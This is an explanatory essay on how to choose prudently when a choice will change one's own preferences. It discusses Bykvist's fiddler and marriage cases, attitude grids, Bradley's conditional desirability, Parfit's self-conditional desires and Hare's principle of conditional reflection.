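# Conditional preferences as a guide to prudence when your preferences will change

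## Choices that change what you will want

In philosophy, prudence means doing what is best for oneself over one's whole life. It has little to do with caution, so a move abroad that looks reckless is prudent if it makes the person's life go better. In *Prudence*, Phillip Bricker (1980) defines the prudent act as the one that would in fact turn out best for the person, whether or not she could have known it at the time. He first evaluates whole lives, then identifies which acts belong to the best life open to her.

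Applying the idea requires a standard of what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three views, on which a person's welfare consists in material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, in a state of mind such as happiness, or in getting what she wishes for. Bricker gives a reason to favor the wish-based view, at least for prudence. Suppose a man wants wealth above all else and plans so well that he gets it. Someone who despises riches may deny that he had a good life, and someone who loves them may call it splendid, but both can agree that he lived prudently, because they judge his prudence by his own idea of the good.

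Defenders of the wish-based view usually count only the wishes a person would keep after calm and informed thought, because people sometimes want things out of ignorance or malice. Preferences also matter on some other theories of well-being. Krister Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points to endorsement theories, on which a life is good for someone when it has some objective worth (moral, intellectual, athletic) and she endorses it. If two lives have equal worth, an endorsement theorist may let the person's preference break the tie, and then needs to know which preference to use.

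It is hard to know what is prudent when your preferences change. Some authors hold that preferences never really change, and that only our beliefs about the options do. Against this view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites habit, social imitation, hormones and age as well-documented influences on what people choose, along with the experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures. Changing preferences are a problem even for someone who does nothing to change them. Bricker describes a man who achieves every goal of his youth and, in old age, looks back on them with disgust. The young man would call the life a success and the old man would call it a waste, and Bricker thinks that neither may decide alone.

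A further difficulty arises when the choice itself changes your preferences. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives two examples in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the Cardiff University blog Open for Debate. Some people who feel fairly indifferent to raising a child become devoted to it once the child arrives. Emigrants tend to shift their values towards those of the society they join, according to research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi. People facing such choices can often foresee the shift, and then have to decide whether to consult the values they hold now or the ones they will hold when they live with the result.

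### The fiddler and the bachelor

Bykvist sharpened the difficulty with two invented cases, in which the preferences a person ends up with depend entirely on what she chooses.

In the career case, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden to become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever life she chooses, she will come to prefer it to the other. Bricker used an earlier version of this example, in which a would-be philosopher's only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming and the alternative is driving a taxi in New York.

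The marriage case is the opposite. A person considering marriage knows how her standards will develop. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that her own falls short, and prefer to be single. If she stays single, she will have laxer standards and prefer to be married. Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other. Bykvist (2006) used the same example in an earlier article, *Prudence for Changing Selves*, to ask what it is prudentially right to do when our actions will shape our preferences.

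In both cases, the person's ranking of the two lives reverses depending on which one she leads. The career case looks benign and the marriage case cruel, but they pose the same problem for anyone who wants to say which life is better for her. Judging by her preferences requires first deciding which of two opposed sets to use.

### Preferring and favouring

So far the cases describe only how she ranks the lives, not whether she likes either of them. Someone can prefer a broken wrist to a broken leg while hating both, or prefer one wonderful holiday to another while loving both. Bykvist therefore separates preferring, which always compares two things, from favouring and disfavouring, which are positive and negative attitudes to one thing taken by itself. Indifference lies between favouring and disfavouring.

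His example is a headache. Most of us prefer having no headache to having one, because we are neutral about not having a headache and negative about having one. If the preference amounted to a positive attitude, every headache-free hour would add something good to our lives, and we could improve our lives by cultivating wants for the absence of all sorts of pains and then satisfying them. That seems wrong, so getting what one merely prefers may mean only avoiding something bad.

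On Bykvist's rough account, to favour something is to be moved to bring it about, to be glad when you think it has happened, or to see it in a good light. To disfavour it is to have the opposite responses. He leaves open which of these responses matters most, because he wants the problem to arise for every theory that gives a person's attitudes a role in what is good for her, whatever kind of attitude that is.

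### The attitude grid

Bykvist lays out all the attitudes in a table, the attitude grid. Each row gives the attitudes a person has in one possible life towards all her possible lives. Each column gives the attitudes she might have towards one life. A positive number stands for favouring, a negative number for disfavouring and zero for indifference. While leading a given life, she prefers one life to another exactly when the row for the life she is leading has a higher number for the first than for the second.

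A simple grid without a reversal would have 10 and 5 in the upper row and 20 and 10 in the lower. Whichever of the two lives she leads, she favours both and prefers the one in the left-hand column. Bykvist's numbers for a career case break that agreement between rows. He does not say which life is which, so the labels here are an illustration:

| | Attitude to the Oxford life | Attitude to the fiddler's life |
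|---|---|---|
| If she leads the Oxford life | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads the fiddler's life | 6 | 8 |

In Oxford she feels neutral about her own life and dislikes the thought of the fiddler's, so she prefers Oxford. In Sweden she likes the thought of both lives but prefers the fiddler's. In each row, the higher number is for the life she is leading at the time.

His numbers for a marriage case, labelled to fit the story, are these:

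| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

If she marries, she will dislike her life and would feel neutral about being single. If she stays single, she will like her life but would like marriage more. Now the higher number in each row is for the life she did not choose.

Unlike the story alone, the grid also shows that only the married person dislikes her life, though both she and the single person wish they had chosen otherwise.

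Bykvist deliberately simplifies the grid. He assumes that a person holds each attitude with the same strength throughout a given life, which sets aside conflicts like that of Bricker's disappointed old man, and that the lives last equally long. The attitudes concern whole lives, not their parts. The person has an attitude to every life in the table, and theorists have already filtered out any ill-informed or incoherent attitudes they refuse to count. At this stage, the signs of the numbers and their order within a row matter, but we cannot yet say that the single person's 8 for marriage is four times as strong as the married person's −2 against it.

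### Looking for a row to trust

Better information need not make the rows agree. Bykvist accepts that it could for people who want a marriage only on condition that they will still want it once they have it. A single person of this kind who truly knew that she would dislike being married might stop wanting it. But someone who thinks matrimony sacred may want to be married whether or not she will go on caring about it, just as a person can want to be honest in later life even if she has by then become a contented liar. Full information about her future feelings need not change what she wants. A theorist could make the rows agree by stipulating that ideal preferences always match what is objectively worth wanting. But then the objective facts would settle what is good for her, whatever she preferred, and she would have no preference left to break the tie between two lives of equal worth.

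One could also give up on a single answer and say that the single life is better relative to the attitudes she would have if married, and marriage is better relative to those she would have if single. These claims are consistent, but they do not help her. She already knew that each set of attitudes favors a different life, and she wanted to know which life is better for her.

The chooser's present preferences are a poor standard for prudence, which concerns the whole of a life, though they seem the obvious candidate if some row or some person has to provide the standard. She is the one deciding, and her present preferences stay the same whichever way she goes. Suppose that on the day of her decision the philosopher still loves academic life and finds the idea of fiddling faintly ridiculous. By her present preferences, Oxford wins. But the grid gives her feelings over the life that follows,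 when she will be lukewarm about Oxford (0), whereas she would have loved Sweden (8). Her present preferences leave out those of the people she might become, although one of them will live with the result for decades and the present chooser is about to disappear. The verdict also depends on the date. If the offer had come a year later, after an infatuation with Swedish music, Sweden would have won, even though neither life would have gone any differently.

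Future preferences look better suited to that, but in a reversal the chooser has no single set of them. Bricker saw that this problem would remain even with a perfect method for settling conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves. His own method takes the value a person assigns to each possible life at each moment and averages it over her lifetime to produce one "timeless" ranking. But her choice affects which moments and values go into the average, so telling her to maximise her timeless preferences is circular.

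### Letting the outcome decide

One way to break the circle is to use the preferences she will have in whichever life she ends up leading. If she goes to Oxford, her choice is judged by her preferences there, and likewise for Sweden. Bricker states this test in order to reject it. Let U<sub>w</sub>(v) be the value that a person leading life w assigns to life v. Then she was ideally prudent in leading w if U<sub>w</sub>(w) is at least as great as U<sub>w</sub>(v) for every life v open to her. In the grid, the number for her own life must be at least as high as any other in its row.

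In the career case, both lives pass the test, because 0 exceeds −2 and 8 exceeds 6, so she will have been perfectly prudent whatever she does. In the marriage case, neither life passes, because −2 is less than 0 and 6 is less than 8. Whether she marries or stays single, the life she chooses will be the worse one.

Passing the test may also mean very little. Bricker imagines a pill that would make a person the willing slave of a wicked master. His life would be miserable, and he would give it a negative value. But the pill would also make him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that might have happened instead, so he would rate life without the pill even lower. If he refuses the pill, he will have a life that he values positively. The test counts swallowing the pill as ideally prudent, because the slave ranks his own life above the alternative, but nobody looking out for himself would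 swallow it. The pill changes the preferences used to judge the choice, and any standard that judges a choice by the preferences the person would have in the chosen life is open to the same manipulation.

Bykvist adds two objections. Marriage would be better for the person who stays single, judged by her actual preferences. But if she had married, it would not have been better, because her preferences would then have turned against it. Bykvist finds it impossible to accept that a life could be better for her and yet not be better if she led it. A defender might reply that "better" here only means "better in her present judgment". Bykvist answers that the question was how well off she would be, not what she now judges to be better.

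His other objection is that if which life is better depends on which one she leads, she must know what she will do before she can learn what she should do. But a rational person who believes that she will marry has nothing left to deliberate about, and one who believes that she will not has stopped treating marriage as a live option, so she learns which life is better too late for it to help her decide. Even if predicting a choice does not end deliberation about it, or if she can reason without a prediction by asking what would be true if she married and what would be true if she did not, this still does not settle her choice. In the career case each option is better than the other if she takes it, and in the marriage case each is worse than the other if she takes it. Nor does it help to look for an option that would still be best once she had taken it, because there are two in the career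 case and none in the marriage case.

### Fixing on the actual world

We can keep the verdict from varying with the choice we imagine by having "actual" always refer to this world. If she in fact marries, her preferences as a married person determine the value of both lives, even when we ask how things would have gone had she stayed single.

Bykvist points out that, however different the single woman would have been in character and outlook, her married counterpart's tastes determine how good the single life would have been for her. In the grid, the single woman likes her life and gives it a 6, while the standard assigns it the married woman's 0. Tying welfare to preferences was appealing because it let a person's good vary with the person, and this version gives that up. It also cannot tell us which of two lives would have been better for a child whom a couple might have conceived but did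 not, because that child has no preferences in the actual world. Nor can the standard guide the chooser, because she cannot tell which preferences are actual until she knows what she is going to do.

Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides on the collective's behalf, using the selves' pooled values rather than treating any one self as authoritative. He thinks she must give some weight to future selves, because her decision affects them, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for her, but he concedes that this doesn't settle the exact weights. In a reversal, the collective's membership also depends on the choice, since the self who has adopted a child belongs to it only if she adopts.

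Bykvist judges each life by how the person would feel while leading it. Another possibility is to ask the chooser, before she chooses, what she now wants to happen if she comes to prefer being single, and what she now wants if she comes to prefer being married. She may have an answer to each question without having a settled preference between marrying and staying single.

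## What a conditional preference is

Before she decides, the philosopher in the career case could say, "If I come to prefer fiddling, I want to be a fiddler," and mean any of five things, which are easy to confuse. She might be wishing for a certain conditional to be true, stating what she wants on a supposition, predicting what she would want later, expressing a desire that will lapse once she stops feeling it, or saying which tastes she would like to have. Only the attitude she holds now, on the supposition that her preference has changed, is a conditional preference.

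The differences show up best if her taste and her job can come apart. In Bykvist's version they cannot, since she prefers fiddling exactly when she fiddles. Suppose instead that she might sit in Oxford longing for Sweden, or play at Swedish dances longing for Oxford. Her life could then go in four ways, and before she chooses she can consider how much she would like each. Some invented numbers:

| | She comes to prefer Oxford | She comes to prefer fiddling |
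|---|---|---|
| She works in Oxford | 9 | −9 |
| She works as a fiddler | −3 | 3 |

These numbers represent her attitudes today, while the rows of the attitude grid represent the attitudes of the people she might become. Suppose she also thinks the four outcomes are equally likely. Their average value is then zero, which simplifies the arithmetic.

### Wishing for a conditional to be true

If the sentence is read as a wish about how the world turns out, it excludes only the outcome in which she comes to prefer fiddling but is not a fiddler. She has good reason to want that excluded, because it is the worst outcome in the table (−9) and the other three average 3. But she can get her wish without going to Sweden, because the conditional is true by default if she avoids folk music and never acquires the taste. She would most like to make it true by working in Oxford and preferring it, which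 is her favorite outcome (9). Someone who dreaded fiddling could have the same wish.

The wish is harder to satisfy if the conditional has to describe what would happen. She might want it to be true that she would be a fiddler if she came to prefer it. Keeping her present tastes does not make this true, so she needs her friend in Sweden's promise to keep a place open for her.

Decision theorists can represent attitudes to possibilities like this one. Richard Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, defines preferences over a set of prospects that includes conditional possibilities as well as factual ones. To show why people might care about what would have happened, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe a hospital with one kidney and two patients who have equal claims to it. They think most of us find it less bad that one patient dies if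 the hospital held a fair lottery, because that patient would have lived if the draw had gone the other way. A place held open in Sweden can matter to the philosopher in the same way, even if she never takes it up. Yet she can want the place without having any view on whether to take it if her taste changes, perhaps because she just likes having options.

### Preferring on a supposition

To form a conditional preference, she supposes that her taste has changed and asks which life she wants on that supposition, so preventing the change is no longer an option. If she supposes that she prefers fiddling, she looks only at the right-hand column of the table, where the fiddler's life (3) beats Oxford (−9). If she supposes that she prefers Oxford, she looks only at the left-hand column, where Oxford (9) beats the fiddler's life (−3).

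Both are deferring conditional preferences, because in each case she wants her later self to get what that self then prefers. A conditional preference can also be non-deferring. For example, the man offered Bricker's slave pill may want his friends to free him if he ever comes to prefer slavery.

Richard Bradley gave conditional attitudes a numerical measure in *Conditional desirability*, a paper that extends the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey's theory assigns a desirability to propositions, that is, to things that might be true or false. As Bradley and Stefánsson set it out, the desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways in which A could be true, each weighted by its probability if A is true:

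Des(A) = Σ<sub>w</sub> Des(w) × P(w | A)

Each w is one way things could go, and P(w | A) is its probability given A. The philosopher could come to prefer fiddling in two equally likely ways, worth −9 and 3, so the desirability of coming to prefer fiddling is −3. The same calculation gives 3 for coming to prefer Oxford. Jeffrey sets the desirability of a tautology at zero. A tautology is true whatever happens, so it carries no news. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that this convention is appealing because it gives positive numbers to propositions that carry good news and negative numbers to those that carry bad news.

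The conditional desirability of A given a condition C is the difference that A makes once C is in place:

Des(A | C) = Des(A and C) − Des(C)

Applied to the philosopher's numbers, the formula gives these results:

| | Supposing she prefers Oxford | Supposing she prefers fiddling |
|---|---|---|
| She works in Oxford | 9 − 3 = 6 | −9 − (−3) = −6 |
| She works as a fiddler | −3 − 3 = −6 | 3 − (−3) = 6 |

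Subtracting the same number from both entries in a column preserves their order and the gap between them. The number subtracted differs between columns, so comparisons across columns can change. She prefers being a contented academic, originally 9, to being a contented fiddler, originally 3, but both entries are now 6. The subtraction removes how much she likes or dislikes the condition itself. Any condition has a desirability of zero given itself, since Des(C and C) − Des(C) = 0.

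A second philosopher has different tastes. If she comes to prefer Oxford, she gives 3 to working there and −9 to fiddling. If she comes to prefer fiddling, she gives −3 to Oxford and 9 to fiddling. After the subtraction, her conditional desirabilities are the same as the first philosopher's. But she would much rather be a contented fiddler than a contented academic, whereas the first philosopher would rather be a contented academic.

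Conditional preferences therefore rank options within a condition but don't compare options across conditions, which matters for anyone hoping to use them to settle a reversal. Comparing across conditions takes an extended preference, which ranks combinations of a life and the preferences one has in it. The four numbers each philosopher started with are an example of an extended preference.

The subtraction may be what creates the gap, though it doesn't change the ranking within each column. Schwarz points out that setting the tautology at zero causes a problem once beliefs are conditional on some further proposition. Suppose the first philosopher keeps her four numbers and becomes certain that she will prefer fiddling. The only outcomes left are worth −9 and 3, so a tautology is now worth −3, and she has to add 3 to everything to return it to zero. Bradley's formula makes this adjustment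 automatically. A theorist who leaves the numbers alone can compare the columns directly, but is then comparing combinations of a job and a taste, which is an extended preference again.

Bykvist's original career case raises a different difficulty, because there the philosopher is certain that her taste will match her job. Jeffrey's average is defined only for propositions with a positive probability, so working in Oxford while preferring fiddling has no defined desirability, and the formula for conditional desirability can't be applied. She can still ask herself what she would want if she were stuck in Oxford with a passion for the fiddle, and she may have a firm answer, but it will be about a life that is not open to her.

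### Wanting to have a preference

Said with enthusiasm, the sentence can also mean that she would like to become someone who loves fiddling. This is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. In the original table, it amounts to comparing the averages of the two columns. The first philosopher would rather come to prefer Oxford (3) than fiddling (−3), and the second would rather come to prefer fiddling. Their conditional preferences are identical, so nobody could work out from those which taste either of them would like to have.

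Smoking is a more familiar example of the same independence. A smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes may still want a cigarette, supposing that he will have the craving. Another smoker with the same wish may, on the same supposition, want his friends to refuse him one.

Ordinary judgments do not clearly support using second-order preferences to pick out which of her possible selves the philosopher should trust. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes research on how people judge someone who rejects one of her own desires. They tend to think that the desire is part of her true self if it is good, but not if it is bad. Their verdicts seem to depend more on what they think of the desire than on whether she wants to have it. Judgments about who someone really is are not judgments about what is good for her, but anyone who wants to base prudence on second-order preferences would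 need some other argument.

### What she would want then

Read as a forecast, the sentence is close to a truism: if she comes to prefer fiddling, she will want to be a fiddler. It describes a counterfactual attitude, one she would have if she led a certain life, whether or not she has any such attitude now. Every entry in Bykvist's attitude grid is of this kind, except the attitudes in the life she actually goes on to lead.

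The two attitudes can be directly opposed, as in the case of the man offered the slave pill. He knows that he would prefer slavery after taking it, but he can still want, just as firmly, not to be a slave in that event.

In *Conditional desirability*, Bradley similarly distinguishes a person's conditional attitudes from the attitudes she is disposed to acquire on learning that the condition is true. On his view, conditional attitudes are part of her current attitudes and come from her thinking about the possibility that the condition is true. If the philosopher learned that she was about to fall in love with fiddling, she might panic and want neither job. Her preferences in the panic can differ from her current preferences for the case in which she falls in love with fiddling, and both can differ from her preferences after ten years of loving the fiddle.

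The moral philosopher R. M. Hare had terms for this contrast. A now-for-now preference is one a person has now about what happens now, such as wanting to leave a dull party. A now-for-then preference is one she has now about what happens at another time or in another situation. A then-for-then preference is one she will have, or would have, at that time or in that situation about what happens then.

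In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of wanting a doctor to tell him the truth at tomorrow's appointment. This is a now-for-then preference, which he calls "now-for-future". If he loses his nerve in the waiting room and would rather hear a comforting lie, this then-for-then preference will conflict with the one he has today.

A conditional preference is a now-for-then preference in which the "then" includes the changed preference. The preference the philosopher would have about her own life while leading it is a then-for-then preference. Hare argued that a person who fully grasps what she would then want must come to have a matching preference now. Even if he is right, the two preferences are distinct, and the philosopher has only the now-for-then preference on the day she decides.

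### Desires that lapse

Many desires are what Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". One of his examples is wanting to go swimming when the moon rises. Someone who has this desire in the afternoon usually wants to swim only if she still feels like it that night. Once she has lost the desire, it "can obviously be ignored", as Parfit puts it in a passage quoted in Shaw's *Desire and Satisfaction* (2019). Parfit contrasts this desire with a wish that someone else's life go well, a dead person's wishes for an estate, and a child's desire to become a poet. These do not lapse merely because the person no longer has them.

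The difference is harder to define than it looks. We cannot define a desire of the moonrise kind as a desire for something the person wants only as long as she wants it, because that is trivially true of every desire. Shaw proposes that the difference lies in our reasons for action. The desire to swim gives someone a reason to swim only while the desire lasts. But if Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it even though Alice no longer wants anything.

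In *Desires* (2008), Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley developed a theory of desire in response to cases like the moonlit swim. (Ben Bradley is not the decision theorist Richard Bradley.) They oppose a standard view on which a desire relates a person to a single proposition and is satisfied if that proposition is true and frustrated if it is false.

Shaw reconstructs McDaniel and Bradley's argument with a man called Tom, who wants to eat. Suppose that Tom loses his appetite but eats anyway, to avoid offending his host. On the standard view, this satisfies his earlier desire, which sounds wrong. Suppose instead that he loses his appetite and goes to bed without eating. On that view, this frustrates his earlier desire, which sounds just as wrong. McDaniel and Bradley conclude that there is a third possibility, in which the desire is cancelled.

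On their theory, a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied when the object is true and frustrated when it is false. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. Unconditional desires have a condition that always holds. A post on Richard Chappell's blog, *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), illustrates the idea with a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa will not have one, but it seems odd to say that this thwarts the child's desire.

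Separating the condition from what Tom wants avoids two problems that arise when both are put into a single proposition. If he wants it to be true that he eats if he still wants to, he could get what he wants by taking a pill that destroys his appetite, much as the philosopher could make her conditional true by avoiding folk music. If he wants both to eat and to have kept his appetite, then losing his appetite thwarts him, although he does not mind losing it. A separate condition does add some complexity. The condition on Tom's desire is that he still has it, and the desire he must still have is itself conditional, so McDaniel and Bradley have to make their analysis even more elaborate.

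Shaw thinks that cases like Tom's do not refute the standard view, because the word "satisfied" is ambiguous. It can mean that what someone wanted has come about, or that the desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends with eating. When Tom eats out of politeness, what he wanted has come about, but his hunger had already gone, so the meal could not end it. We can call his desire satisfied in one sense and unsatisfied in the other without contradicting ourselves or adding a third outcome. Shaw allows that other puzzles may still give us reason to accept McDaniel and Bradley's theory, if it solves them.

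This disagreement makes little difference to someone choosing between lives. Tom's old desire gives him no reason to eat now, whether the loss of his appetite cancelled the desire or just ended a reason for him to eat.

The philosopher's present love of academic life may be like Tom's appetite. If so, her wish to work in Oxford lapses on the supposition that she comes to prefer fiddling. It doesn't follow that she now wants to be a fiddler in that event. The lapse removes a reason against Sweden but doesn't give her a reason to go, and she may have no view about what should happen then. Nor can her sentence express a desire to fiddle that is conditional on its own persistence, because she has no desire to fiddle today.

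It is also unclear how many desires carry the proviso. Another post on Chappell's blog, *theorizing about desire* (2008), discusses the philosopher Liz Harman's suggestion that many children's desires to be firemen when they grow up are unconditional. On her view, the child hasn't thought the desire through and takes for granted that he will still want to be a fireman as an adult. The post replies that calling the desire conditional neatly explains why it doesn't affect the adult's welfare if he no longer wants the job.

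That is an advantage only if nothing else explains the same fact. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper attributes to Parfit the thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. If the thesis is true, the child's wish stops mattering whether or not it was conditional. But Luper doubts Parfit's case for it.

### Ideals and better information

Bykvist's point that better information would remove some reversals but not others depends on a slightly adapted version of Parfit's distinction. The swimmer's condition is about a later moment in the same life, while the single person's is about another possible life, the one she would lead if she married. Bykvist guesses that many people now want marriage only on this condition.

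The numbers in his marriage grid show how such a person's reversal could vanish. Suppose the single person, who gives marriage 8 and the single life 6, learns how she would feel as a wife, and her 8 for marriage lapses. If it drops to 0, the number for indifference, she now prefers the single life by 6 to 0. The married person already preferred it by 0 to −2, so both rows now rank the single life higher.

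The same treatment helps less with the career grid, which Bykvist does not work through in this way. In Sweden the fiddler gives Oxford 6, but in Oxford she would feel neutral about her life there, so the 6 drops to 0. In Oxford the academic gives fiddling −2, but she would not dislike it if she did it, so the −2 rises to 0. The outright conflict is gone, but the academic is only indifferent between the two lives, whereas the fiddler prefers Sweden by 8 to 0.

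Ideals do not lapse like this. According to Bykvist, ideals are characteristically, and perhaps by definition, not conditional on their own persistence. The believer in sacred matrimony therefore keeps her 8, and her reversal remains.

Bykvist adds that even with all the facts and no errors of reasoning, what a person would want depends on her psychological make-up, and the options in question may drastically change her personality and beliefs. To guarantee agreement, a theorist would have to show that her wants under ideal conditions would be unaffected even by changes like these, which Bykvist calls a tall order.

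An ideal can also produce a non-deferring conditional preference. The believer in sacred matrimony wants to be married even on the supposition that she comes to prefer the single life. A more easygoing person with the same grid may want to be single in that case. They would have the same feelings in each possible life, but they disagree about what should happen if those feelings arise. So we cannot work out a person's conditional preferences from the grid alone.

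People claim to want some things to happen even if they later stop wanting them. Rønnow-Rasmussen mentions someone who wants to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then he has selfish reasons for no longer wanting to. He also mentions deathbed wishes, which concern a time when the person will no longer exist. We understand what it would be to fulfil such desires, so he rejects the idea that time alone makes a past preference impossible to fulfil.

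A separate question is whether fulfilling a desire benefits a person who has since lost it. According to the abstract of a talk called *Past Desires and Well-being*, H. E. Baber holds that it does, provided the desire was not conditional on its own persistence. The speaker argues that people who equate well-being with the fulfilment of desires must reject this view.

Rønnow-Rasmussen illustrates the difficulty with a man who has inherited his parents' house and does not care whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling it but now has some interest in doing so. If only the strength of a preference matters, and past preferences count equally with present ones, he should keep the house. His sister will then be frustrated for the sake of something she no longer wants, which Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks most people would find hard to accept.

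One could exclude the sister's old preference by valuing only the pleasure people take in getting what they want. But that would also exclude many present preferences, such as his own wish for his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows about it. The believer in sacred matrimony could later find herself in the sister's situation. If she marries and then loses her faith in the institution, her present wish to be married will be a past preference too, and she will be the one living in the marriage.

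## Whether people hold preferences about their own changed preferences

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare argued that anyone who fully understands what she might come to want must already have a deferring conditional preference about it. This was a step in his argument for preference utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. If he is right, anyone who lacks deferring conditional preferences has failed to grasp what some possible life would be like.

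### Hare's argument

Hare also distinguishes conditional preferences from counterfactual attitudes, but he thinks nobody can fully understand her own counterfactual attitude without having a matching conditional preference. If she knows that she would want something in a given situation, and what wanting it would be like, then she now wants it to happen if she is ever in that situation, as strongly as she would want it then. He regards this as a conceptual truth, which holds because of what the words mean and needs no support from psychology.

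The philosopher Allan Gibbard later named this the principle of conditional reflection. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, notes that Hare approved of Gibbard's account of the argument and thought many other writers had misread him.

*Logic, Fact and Representation*, Rønnow-Rasmussen's study of Hare, explains that the argument depends on what it takes to know a preference and on the meaning of the word "I". Someone who believes in the abstract that she would love fiddling, but never thinks about it, doesn't yet know what that would be like. She has to represent to herself being the fiddler, with the fiddler's desires as well as the job. Hare thinks she has to learn what those desires are from memory, from what other people tell her or by analogy with her own experience, and not from imagination.

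According to Hare, a speaker who calls someone "I" takes the side of that person's preferences, as well as picking her out by her body, memories and character. If I think of the person who will be in the dentist's chair tomorrow as myself, I already want that person not to suffer. So once the philosopher thinks of the fiddler as herself, she already wants the fiddler to get what the fiddler wants, as strongly as the fiddler does.

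Rønnow-Rasmussen illustrates this with a man who dislikes opera but imagines being someone who longs to hear Verdi's *Rigoletto*. On Hare's view, the man now wants someone to play *Rigoletto* if he is ever in that person's position, and wants it as much as the opera lover does, though he can still hope to avoid hearing it tonight.

In the career case, the principle would give the philosopher both deferring preferences, one for each taste she might acquire. It would also let us work out her conditional preferences from the attitude grid. Two people with the same grid could disagree about what should happen if their tastes changed only if one of them did not understand some of the lives in it.

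### Sadists, Socrates and the word "I"

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, offers sadism as a counterexample to the principle. He knows that if he had a sadistic disposition, he would want to cause pain. But he doesn't now want himself to cause pain if he becomes a sadist, because he judges that the preference would be corrupt. He suggests that the principle needs some qualification, and that perhaps we should read it as a requirement of rationality rather than a conceptual truth. It would then describe ideally integrated people who have confidence in their own preferences.

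This removes most of the principle's value as evidence about what people want. A conceptual truth would guarantee that anyone with enough understanding has deferring preferences, whereas a rational requirement implies only that she ought to have them. The exemption for corrupt preferences also leaves the chooser to judge which preferences are corrupt. The believer in sacred matrimony will probably see losing her faith in marriage as a corruption and so exempt herself.

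Hare could try to exclude the sadist's preferences by counting only rational ones. When discussing other people's desires, he sets aside those that would not survive exposure to logic and the facts, a test he takes from the philosopher Richard Brandt. But he conceded to Brandt that some bizarre desires might pass. Both a sadist and the man who has taken Bricker's slave pill can be well informed and consistent.

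Daskal defends a more limited argument of Hare's kind. He is unsure whether people can stand back from their preferences and criticise them, which Hare thought impossible, so he relies on what people prescribe, meaning what they think ought to happen. If someone has a low opinion of her own worth because of her upbringing, a person imagining himself in her place may have to adopt the prescriptions she would make if she valued herself properly. A similar rule for one's own future would let the man offered the slave pill follow the prescriptions the slave would make if he recognised his own worth. The man would then be deferring to a version of his later self that he had corrected.

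Even if "I" has both a descriptive and a prescriptive meaning, as Hare holds, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks in *Logic, Fact and Representation* why we couldn't separate them and use a purely descriptive "I". Hare himself argued this way against philosophers who thought that certain descriptive words commit a speaker to certain attitudes. He replied that we can always change our concepts and use such words without the attitude. With a purely descriptive "I", the philosopher could know all about the fiddler, and know that the fiddler would be her, without caring about the fiddler's preferences. Most people do care about what happens to them, but the meaning of "I" wouldn't guarantee it.

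Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object to Hare with the case of Socrates, whose friends don't want him to drink the hemlock. Socrates believes that drinking it is the only virtuous option. He can accept that in his friends' place he would want what they want, and remain unmoved, because he thinks he would then be less alert to virtue. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that Hare requires only that Socrates form these preferences, not that he treat them as considerations to reason about, as Pettit and Smith assume. This reply shows that Socrates could have such preferences without citing them, but it gives no reason to think that he does.

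### Preferences about different situations

Even if the principle is true, it might not give Hare what he wanted. He hoped to turn conflicts between people into conflicts within one person, who could settle them like any other conflict between her own desires. G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson found a gap in this plan, which Rabinowicz explains with the example of a professor whose students are waiting for him at the department. The professor wants to cycle there, with strength 4, but John and Mary want him to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. By imagining himself in their places, he acquires preferences against cycling of the same strengths. If he could add these to his own preference, the total for cycling would be 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and he should drive.

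However, the three preferences concern different situations. One is about what he should do as things are, another about what should happen if he were John, and the third about what should happen if he were Mary. If he cycles, he satisfies the first and frustrates neither of the others, because he is not John or Mary. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

The philosopher in the career case would be in a similar position. Suppose Hare's principle gives her a preference for fiddling if she comes to love fiddling, and a preference for teaching if she comes to love Oxford. These preferences concern different situations, so they don't conflict, and she has nothing to weigh.

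In 1996 Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to close the gap in Hare's argument. A moral judgment must be the same for every situation that differs only in who occupies which role. So the professor has to replace his three preferences (4, −3, −2) with a uniform set (x, x, x), and they suggested that he should change his mind as little as possible. If we measure the change by ordinary Euclidean distance, he has to choose x so as to minimise

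(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)²

The solution is the average, −1/3. It is negative, so he should drive, as preference utilitarians would say.

Rabinowicz later found the solution not fully satisfactory. If we instead add up the absolute differences, the best uniform value need not be the average. For preferences of 6, 0 and −3, the average is 1, but the sum of the differences is smallest at 0, and would remain so however much stronger the first preference became. Euclidean distance gives extra weight to large departures from anyone's preference, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians don't share. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why this measure should be the one that leads to utilitarianism. He also doubts that minimal change suits preferences as well as it suits beliefs, since giving up a preference, unlike giving up a belief, need not mean giving up something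 one takes to be true.

Even if the solution works in ethics, it doesn't help the philosopher, because it depends on the moral demand for uniformity. There is nothing wrong with her wanting to fiddle if she loves fiddling and to teach if she loves teaching.

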